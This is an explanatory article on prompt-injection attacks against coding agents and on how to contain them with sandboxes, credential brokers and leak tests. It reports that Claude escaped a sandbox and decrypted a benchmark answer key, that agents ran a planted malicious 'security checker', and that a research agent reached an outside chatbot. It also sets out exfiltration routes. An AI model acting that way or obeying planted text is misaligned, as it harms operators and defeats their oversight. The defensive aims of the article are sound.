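Real models have taken unwanted shortcuts too. Anthropic reports cases in which nobody had asked for the harmful step, such as Claude escaping a sandbox to finish a task or decrypting a benchmark's answer key.

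Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens, so the cases are a poor guide to how often an agent that updates dependencies would do something similar. They do show that a model can reach its goal in a way its operator didn't anticipate. The best objection to the argument about attackers is that operators can keep strangers' text away from the agent, but that wouldn't prevent this behavior.

### Bounties without public warnings

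If an attack uses only intended functions, it isn't clear who should deal with it. Vendors have called some reported attacks on agents expected behaviour, including several reported by Lee and colleagues. The vendors accepted and paid for the "Comment and Control" reports but issued no public warning.

According to Lyons, Anthropic paid the researcher Aonan Guan $100 in November 2025, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 in March 2026 after first calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so users couldn't look up whether their version was affected. Guan objected that some users have pinned their set-up to a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable". An attacker can restore an innocent title and delete the agent's comment afterwards, so a victim who isn't warned may notice nothing.

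None of the vendors answered Lyons's questions. The closest thing to a defence is Anthropic's documentation, which advises using the tool to review only trusted pull requests. On this view, an operator who lets strangers trigger the tool has ignored the instructions. There is also a technical reason to hesitate over issuing a CVE, since an entry normally lists the affected versions and the one that fixes the problem, and a design weakness may have no fixed version.

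That reason is weak here. Anthropic rated the problem critical and then blocked the program that had exposed the keys, so the older version was more dangerous than the newer one. An advisory would have told users of the older version to update. Operators read documentation when they set up a tool, but few reread it once the tool is working.

The case for treating an issue as the operator's responsibility is stronger when no update exists. Even then, the vendor chooses the default settings and knows more about the danger than most customers do. The operator chooses the credentials and decides who can start the job. In "Comment and Control", it took decisions by both the vendor and the operator to expose the credentials.

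### MCP servers started by a local command

A similar disagreement concerns external tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Some of these tools run as servers on the user's own computer, and NVIDIA explains that the configuration for each server includes the shell command that starts it. Anyone who can write the configuration can therefore choose a command that the harness will run. This is by design, because the protocol needs some way to start the server.

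Anthropic treats local servers like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. It moved them out of the virtual machine in Claude Cowork because they were harder to audit there and tended to break when the machine was updated, and because some had to work with databases or other programs on the user's computer. A user who installs a database program doesn't expect its maker to guarantee that every command in its settings is harmless, and Anthropic applies the same standard to local servers.

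NVIDIA's red team is less willing to rely on the user's decision. It points out that commands that start these servers often run outside the agent's sandbox, and that configuration files can arrive with a project or change after the user has set them up. The team wants the operating system to stop the agent from changing these files, even with the user's approval, so that only a person can change them, by editing them directly. It also recommends running the servers inside the sandbox.

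Both positions make sense for the cases their supporters have in mind. Someone who looks for a database connector, reads about it and installs it has chosen to run that software, but someone who downloads a project to read its code may not realise that a settings file in it can start a program. Asking users whether they trust the folder only partly solves this problem, since the prompt doesn't necessarily tell them which commands will run.

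### AI Now's demonstration

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, goes further and advises against many of these deployments. Its argument starts with an experiment by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, published on 8 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. AI companies and the US government were promoting agents as a way to find security flaws in open-source code. Milanov and Khlaaf tested whether an attacker could use the code under review to attack the agent reviewing it.

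The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a test using a copy of geopy, an ordinary Python library for looking up locations. The institute added a malicious program disguised as a security checker, harmless source code that appeared to belong to the program, and a README note recommending the checker. The library never called any of these files. The institute then asked Claude Code and Codex to run security tests on the project. Both were in modes where an AI filter, instead of a person, decides whether most commands may run.

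The agents read the README, then found and inspected the checker. They judged it safe and useful for the review and ran it without asking the user, which started the attacker's program on the machine that hosted the agent.

Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked, unchanged, on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both models ran the program anyway. Simply making models better at spotting oddities wouldn't have stopped those runs.

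Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, and they warn that results can vary. They stopped once the program ran and didn't try to break out of a sandbox or steal anything. They also didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after the brief. An operator can't use these results to estimate how likely the attack is, but the claim that the configuration is exploitable requires only that the attack be possible, and a few successes are enough to show that.

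The demonstration fell outside the scope of both vendors' disclosure policies. Milanov and Khlaaf informed them anyway, and offered to help reproduce it.

### Whether to deploy at all

AI Now therefore recommends against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can either run arbitrary code or access a security-critical environment, including its own host machine and remote services. The advice also covers agents that can do neither, if their output informs security decisions or feeds an automated process that doesn't sanitize its input. The maintainers' agent goes against this advice in several ways, and most coding agents that read other people's code would also go against it.

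The AI Now Institute doesn't consider human approval an adequate safeguard either. In its summary of the work, it argues that people under time pressure tend to trust automated suggestions and tire of prompts, so they can't intervene meaningfully. It adds that staff without security expertise wouldn't recognise the signs of this attack, and that having someone check every action defeats the purpose of automation.

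Anthropic agrees with much of this argument, including that no defence inside the model will ever be fully effective and that people stop reading approval prompts. But it argues that not using agents means giving up more as they become able to do the work of a person or a whole team. It therefore wants operators to limit the damage agents can do and deploy them within that limit. It considers the boundaries around the environment the most important, because they hold whatever the model does.

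AI Now and Anthropic disagree mainly about how far those boundaries can be trusted. AI Now cites two 2026 vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox and argues that an attacker who can already run code may use such a flaw to escape. In Anthropic's experience, long-established components, such as the software that runs virtual machines, have held up, while its own newer additions have failed. Both accounts can be true, because Claude Code's sandbox is fairly new. Together they suggest that operators should prefer old, widely tested barriers to ones built for agents.

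AI Now's evidence doesn't support giving up on containment in ordinary software work. An attacker who runs a program in a virtual machine without keys or network access gains little without exploiting a separate flaw. The remaining chance of an escape is much harder to accept in a power grid or a weapons system. AI Now directs its recommendations at organisations with safety-critical operations, where its caution is easier to defend, though the advice as worded would cover almost everyone.

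The two organizations also have different interests, since Anthropic sells the agents whose use it defends. But Anthropic accepts that some systems shouldn't be released. It held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high, and said it expects wider releases of similarly capable models once defenders have strengthened critical systems. Neither organization would approve of the maintainers' job as it stands. AI Now would tell them to switch the agent off, while under Anthropic's approach they would first take away the keys and restrict the network.

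### OWASP's category

In December 2025, OWASP, a security community known for its ranked lists of software risks, published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed. The fifth entry is "Unexpected Code Execution", which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes as the danger that ordinary language becomes a new way to achieve remote code execution.

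The category covers both old flaws and intended functions. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it as crafted prompts or poisoned input that lead to unsafe generated code, shell commands or the unsafe loading of stored program objects. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05* includes cases where legitimate tools used in sequence give an attacker code execution. It also notes that traditional security controls miss code that an agent writes as it works, because no one could have reviewed it beforehand.

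"Unexpected" is a slightly awkward word when an agent's job is to run code, since the only surprise for the operator is who chose the code.

The combined configuration also doesn't fit a single entry. Stolen credentials belong mainly under "Identity & Privilege Abuse", a hijacked task under "Agent Goal Hijack" and a malicious package under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". None of the ten entries is specifically about open network access. A team that assesses the list one entry at a time could therefore rate each risk as moderate and overlook what the conditions allow together.

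### What government agencies advise

David C's post for the NCSC comes closest to stating the argument in full. He writes that when a model can call tools, the operator should assess the impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This is the same as setting $p = 1$. He wants the system's actions to be limited by safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

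He still sees a use for measures that make attacks harder, such as marking outside text as data. He is much more doubtful about filters that search for known hostile phrases, since attackers can always reword them, and he warns buyers to distrust any product said to "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends recording failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may expose them.

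He worries most that developers will repeat the history of SQL injection. People described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins. If developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection, he expects a similar wave of attacks, and this time there may be no complete fix.

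On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put containment and the ability to undo actions ahead of efficiency.

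The agencies address two of the three conditions directly. They want temporary credentials that expire when a job is complete, with additional rights issued only when a privileged action needs them. They also list outbound network traffic among the actions a person should approve, along with system resets and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

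Following the advice on network traffic literally would be unworkable for the maintainers, because their agent may open dozens of connections while installing one package. The advice makes more sense for connections to unfamiliar destinations. The agencies also don't say how an organisation should decide that a task is low-risk. Changing a version number is a very routine task, but the maintainers' agent then publishes the result to everyone who uses the library.

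The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. A conventional program could do much of the maintainers' work by checking for new versions on a schedule, without reading any issues.

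## Building a deployment that survives a hijacked agent

A scheduled program could do part of the maintainers' work, but suppose they keep the agent because it can tell which dependency a vague bug report is about. To ensure that a stranger who takes over the agent gains very little, the maintainers need to put a boundary around the agent's code and choose carefully what to leave inside it.

### What the sandbox shares with the host

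The host is the machine that a sandbox runs on. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program's requests to open files, start processes and use the network. Types of sandbox differ mainly in whether the code inside them makes those requests to the host's kernel.

Operating-system sandboxes, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, restrict an ordinary process. A container also gives the code its own file system, process list and network connections, but the code still uses the host's kernel. gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code in its chat product, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most of the code's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host. A micro-virtual machine has its own complete kernel and virtual hardware. Firecracker, a widely used program for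 running micro-virtual machines, can start one in a few hundred milliseconds.

| Isolation | Kernel the code uses | What an attacker can gain from a kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's | Control of the host |
| Container | The host's | Control of the host and the other containers on it |
| gVisor | gVisor's, which runs on the host's | Control of gVisor's process; a flaw in the host's kernel helps only if gVisor's own requests can trigger it |
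| Micro-virtual machine | Its own | Control of that virtual machine; reaching the host takes another flaw |

In April 2026, a Linux flaw called Copy Fail showed the difference between containers and virtual machines. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the flaw dated from 2017 and let an ordinary user change four bytes in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. An attacker could use this to gain higher privileges and escape from a container. The kernel inside a virtual machine has the same flaw, but Kemerer and Sarvepalli (2026) explain that an attacker can't use it directly to reach the host, so the damage stays inside the virtual machine.

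NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation for agents because they run arbitrary code by design, which lets an attacker target the kernel directly. It considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but possibly weaker than a virtual machine. Virtualisation adds some delay, but this is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

A strong boundary doesn't protect anything inside it. GitHub's own CI machines are virtual machines that are discarded after each job, so the maintainers already have the strongest kind of isolation in the table. But an attacker doesn't need to escape, because all three credentials are in the machine with the agent. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that a sandboxed agent with secrets and internet access can still leak them.

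### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. If an operator restricts only file access, a hijacked agent can send out everything it can read. By default, it can read most files on the computer, including SSH keys.

If the operator restricts only the network, the agent can add a command to a shell startup file. The next time the user opens a terminal, the command runs outside the sandbox with open network access. An attacker can also redirect a trusted program without planting any code. For example, changing an address in Git's settings can make Git send data to the attacker's server.

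Some files let programs communicate with each other. Docker, a common program for running containers, receives commands through a special file called a socket. Code that can open the socket can make Docker start a container with access to the host's files, so Anthropic warns that allowing access to the socket effectively gives access to the host.

### What the harness starts outside the boundary

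If a sandbox covers only shell commands, as Claude Code's does, anything else the harness starts runs with the user's full access, including hooks, local MCP servers and the status line command. WebFetch and the file tools follow separate permission rules, so blocking shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the agent from reading it with its file tools.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's settings, Git's hooks and several similar files, because a sandboxed command could otherwise add a hook to the project's settings that would later run without restrictions. Users can't exempt any of these files individually, but they can still create a way around the sandbox by letting certain commands run outside it. For example, if a developer exempts Docker Compose, which starts containers described in a project file, the agent can edit that file and then run the exempted command.

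The more thorough fix is to put the whole harness inside a boundary, using a container, a virtual machine, or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which relies on the same operating-system features. On Linux, according to Anthropic, the runtime lists the protected files only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a repository the agent downloads during the session.

### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's red team divides its advice into controls it considers mandatory and controls it recommends.

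| Control | Status | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Allow connections only to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Data theft and remote control |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | Commands planted in startup files, and replaced programs |
| Block writes to agent configuration, wherever it is | Mandatory | Hooks and tool servers that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | A search for keys and other useful data |
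| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Hostile hooks and start-up commands |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Kernel flaws |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Reuse of an old approval |
| Supply only the secrets that a task needs | Recommended | Theft of unrelated keys |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Keys and code left over from earlier work |

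The ranking suits a developer's laptop, where the developer is present and the agent works on the developer's own files. For an unattended job that reads public issues, removing secrets should be a mandatory control. A hijacked agent can still send a key to a permitted destination, and NVIDIA itself says that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls in place.

NVIDIA also wants a fresh approval for every exception, because if a user lets the agent edit a startup file once for a good reason and that approval is saved, an attacker could use it to edit the file later. Claude Code is more lenient and lets users approve a new host for the rest of the session or permanently. Fresh approvals make each exception safer, but they bring back the constant prompts that people stop reading.

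Sandboxing eases that conflict. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that it cut permission prompts by 84%, so a developer who used to see 100 prompts would see about 16, mostly for actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. The figure comes from the company's own staff and measures interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system from October 2026 that combines most of these controls. The system runs each job in its own Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. The machine can communicate only with the host, over three narrow channels. One carries commands in and results out, another carries web requests, and the third delivers the start-up settings once and then closes. A separate program called the signer, which the agent can't reach, checks each command sent in, each connection and each changed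 file against a policy. It also signs a record of every decision, so an outsider can later verify that nobody has altered it.

Suppose the maintainers run a dependency update in the machine. The host copies the project into it, leaving out Git's internal folder and the files that usually hold credentials. When the agent installs a package, the installer passes the registry's name to a proxy on the host. If the name is on the allowlist, the host looks up the address, refuses internal addresses such as the cloud metadata service, and connects to the exact address it checked.

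If the name isn't on the allowlist, the host doesn't look it up until both the signer and a person have approved the connection, because even a lookup can carry data. If no answer comes within two minutes, the connection fails. The machine can't make its own lookups, which closes the route that one of OpenAI's research agents used to contact an outside chatbot, as OpenAI reported in September 2026.

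The operator's keys stay on the host, and code in the machine has only placeholders. The proxy inserts a real key into one named header, only on requests to destinations listed by exact hostname. In traffic it can read, the proxy also blocks the key anywhere else it appears, including in several common encodings, and removes it from responses.

When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a patch, a file listing every altered line. A person can read the patch before applying it. The host treats the patch as hostile input and checks that Git would interpret it the same way the host does. The signer must then approve every file before the host writes any of them. Unless the operator explicitly allows it, a patch can't change CI definitions, Git settings, editor tasks or credential files. Anything the agent wrote outside the project folder is deleted with the machine.

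Ghosh tests this with 13 end-to-end checks, each covering one typical case. All 13 passed on a GitHub CI machine on 26 October 2026. In one, a request to an unlisted website waits for approval and fails. In others, the host refuses requests to the metadata address, a package installs from a permitted registry, and a test server receives the real key even though code in the machine can read only the placeholder. When a command puts that placeholder in the wrong header, the proxy blocks the request.

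Ghosh also tested the system's parsers with large amounts of malformed input, then found and fixed nine flaws. The worst could have let a malformed request send a real key to another site while the signed record named only the permitted site. Six of the nine flaws were in the proxy, which fits Anthropic's experience that newly written proxies fail more often than established virtual machine software.

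This is an early system, and the evidence for it comes from its author, Ghosh, who has not measured its speed or had a capable agent try to break out of it. It doesn't yet use Firecracker's "jailer", which confines the virtual machine software in case an attacker escapes the virtual machine. The signer records a script that the operator starts but not the hundred commands the script may run. The proxy controls which hosts the agent contacts but not what it sends them, so a permitted host can pass data on to an attacker.

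Ghosh's comparison with other products already looks out of date on one point. Ghosh knows of no agent sandbox that keeps credentials outside while letting the agent use them, but Anthropic's documentation describes such a feature in Claude Code. That feature also uses placeholders. Users must configure it and turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic.

### Rebuilding the maintainers' job

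The maintainers can improve their deployment one change at a time, without adopting a new system. They start by splitting the work into two jobs. One reads the issue and prepares the update. The other publishes releases, starts only when a maintainer requests it, never reads issues and shares no cache with the first. The split achieves little while the publishing token is still in the agent's environment, because a hijacked agent could copy the token and publish from elsewhere.

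They therefore remove the publishing token from the agent's job and give it only to the release job. A hijacked agent can no longer publish a release directly, but it can still steal the model API key. It can also use the repository token to change a build script that the release job will run with the publishing token.

The maintainers then move both remaining credentials to a broker outside the agent's environment. For the repository token, they can follow Claude Code's cloud version, where Git inside the sandbox has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the repository and the branch, then adds the real token and forwards the push to GitHub. Their broker should allow pushes to one branch only and refuse any change to CI definitions, since a changed definition could run on the next push, before anyone has read it.

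McKerchar describes a stricter design, in which the agent chooses from a few fixed functions, such as "propose version 2.4 of this package", and the broker, not the agent, writes every request to the service. The agent can't improvise, and someone has to define a function for each task, but an agent with a job this narrow would lose little.

With the broker in place, a hijacked agent can't steal either key. It can still run up model charges until the job ends, push harmful code to its branch, and keep a connection open to the attacker's server.

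To cut off that server, the maintainers restrict the job's network access to the broker and a few package registries. The attacker can no longer steer the agent live or have it download a program from an unlisted host. A hijacked agent can still install a malicious package from a permitted registry and leak data through a permitted service. Ghosh gives the example of the public Go package proxy, which fetches each package from the host specified in its name, so an agent could use a package name to send data to a domain the attacker chooses.

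The maintainers should also discard the machine after each job. GitHub does this on its own machines, but a team that uses a permanent server has to arrange it. Deleting the machine removes planted startup files, altered programs and any copied data, but the attacker keeps whatever the job saved elsewhere. In the Cline attack that Khan described, poisoned files would have stayed in the build cache after the job ended, so the agent's job must not write to a cache that other jobs use. The same applies to an agent's memory, because a poisoned entry would load again in every later session.

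Finally, the maintainers review the output. A genuine dependency update changes only the list of dependencies and the lock file, which records exact versions. A short program can therefore reject any branch that changes something else. A job without credentials then tests and builds the library, and a maintainer decides whether to merge the change. For a release, the publishing job uploads the finished file without running any of the project's code. Similarly, in Ghosh's example workflow, the job with permission to change the repository runs none of the repository's code.

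| Job | Reads public issues | Runs project or package code | Credentials it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the update | Yes | Yes | None; a broker uses two on its behalf |
| Test and build | No | Yes | None |
| Publish | No | No | Publishing token |

A hijacked agent can still propose a malicious package that looks like a sensible update. If the maintainer approves it, none of the boundaries will stop the team from releasing a library that depends on the attacker's code. The maintainers could accept only package versions that are at least a few days old. StepSecurity detected the malicious Cline release within fourteen minutes, so even a short wait would avoid some attacks, but not those still undetected when the wait ends.

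The attacker now has to deceive a person, and the worst outcome is one that any project risks when it accepts a dependency.

### Testing the boundary

Ordinary work won't reveal a hole in the sandbox, so the maintainers have to attack their own deployment. They should run a script that performs the attacker's steps exactly where the agent's commands run. A hostile test issue alone isn't enough, because if the model refuses to follow it, the team has tested only the model and not the sandbox.

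The maintainers can detect leaks with decoy credentials, or canary tokens, which are fake keys that alert their owner when someone tries to use them. They can put one in an environment variable and another in a file, then have the script try to get them out. Afterwards they look for the decoys, including encoded copies, in the job's log, its comments, its branch, any shared cache and a test server they control. They can leave the decoys in place as an alarm. McKerchar suggests a more general version, in which a network monitor learns which service each secret belongs to and raises an alert if the secret appears in a request to any other service.

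The script should also try actions that the rules forbid: connecting to an unlisted website, a numeric address and the metadata service, looking up a name, and pushing to the wrong branch. It should make some permitted requests too, because a broken network would pass every blocking test. The team should then switch off the proxy and confirm that the job stops. Tracekit Box has a test of this kind, which confirms that the system won't start without its signer.

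The script can test what code in the sandbox can read by listing the environment variables and running processes, opening the usual credential files and printing the address of the Git remote. It should find only decoys and placeholders. This check can catch mistakes such as a faulty pattern in Claude Code's credential feature, which lets a user give a pattern that marks the secret part of a file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry by default, and sandboxed commands can read the real file.

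The tests have to match the way the agent will run. Commands that a developer types at Claude Code's prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic advises having Claude run the test commands. When someone is present, Claude Code's shell sandbox can prompt for approval before a command connects to an unlisted host. In the mode that skips approvals, which can be used for unattended work, the sandbox allows the connection unless the operator has turned on a strict allowlist. A developer who tested only the first mode would overestimate the protection in the second.

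Updates can change the result too. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy would connect to any address a permitted domain name resolved to, including an internal one. The current version refuses local addresses such as the metadata service's. The maintainers should rerun the script after every update and every change to the job.

### What it costs

Stronger boundaries take more work to set up. Anthropic rates its shell sandbox as minimal effort on a Mac, a ready-made development container as medium and a virtual machine as high. Its hosted sessions need no setup, but the operator relies on Anthropic's boundary. For the maintainers, removing the publishing token is probably the easiest change and the one that does the most good. The broker takes the most work because they have to run, test and update it.

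Restrictions also break ordinary tools. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's shell sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from it because they don't use the proxy. On a Mac, Git can't connect over SSH, and command-line tools for GitHub and Google's cloud may reject the proxy's connections. The usual workaround is to run the tool outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. A team that does this for every tool that fails will gradually lose the sandbox's protection, so it should first try allowing only the missing folder or host.

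The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and Anthropic found that the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The company then moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs.

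Companies may also be unable to monitor what the agent is doing. Many install endpoint detection software, which checks a computer for suspicious programs, file access and connections. Cowork's virtual machine appears in that software as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. McKerchar, writing for Sophos, which sells endpoint detection software, names containers and short-lived virtual machines as common blind spots and advises installing the software on every host that runs an agent.

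Ghosh argues against relying on a monitor inside the virtual machine, because an attacker who controls the machine can stop the monitor or feed it false information. Tracekit Box instead records what passes through the exits. An attacker can't tamper with that record from inside, but the record misses anything that never reaches an exit, such as a failed search for keys. A team that can run both should do so, and treat the outside record as more reliable. Either way, the team has to copy the logs off the machine before the job ends, because discarding the machine destroys the evidence of an attack.
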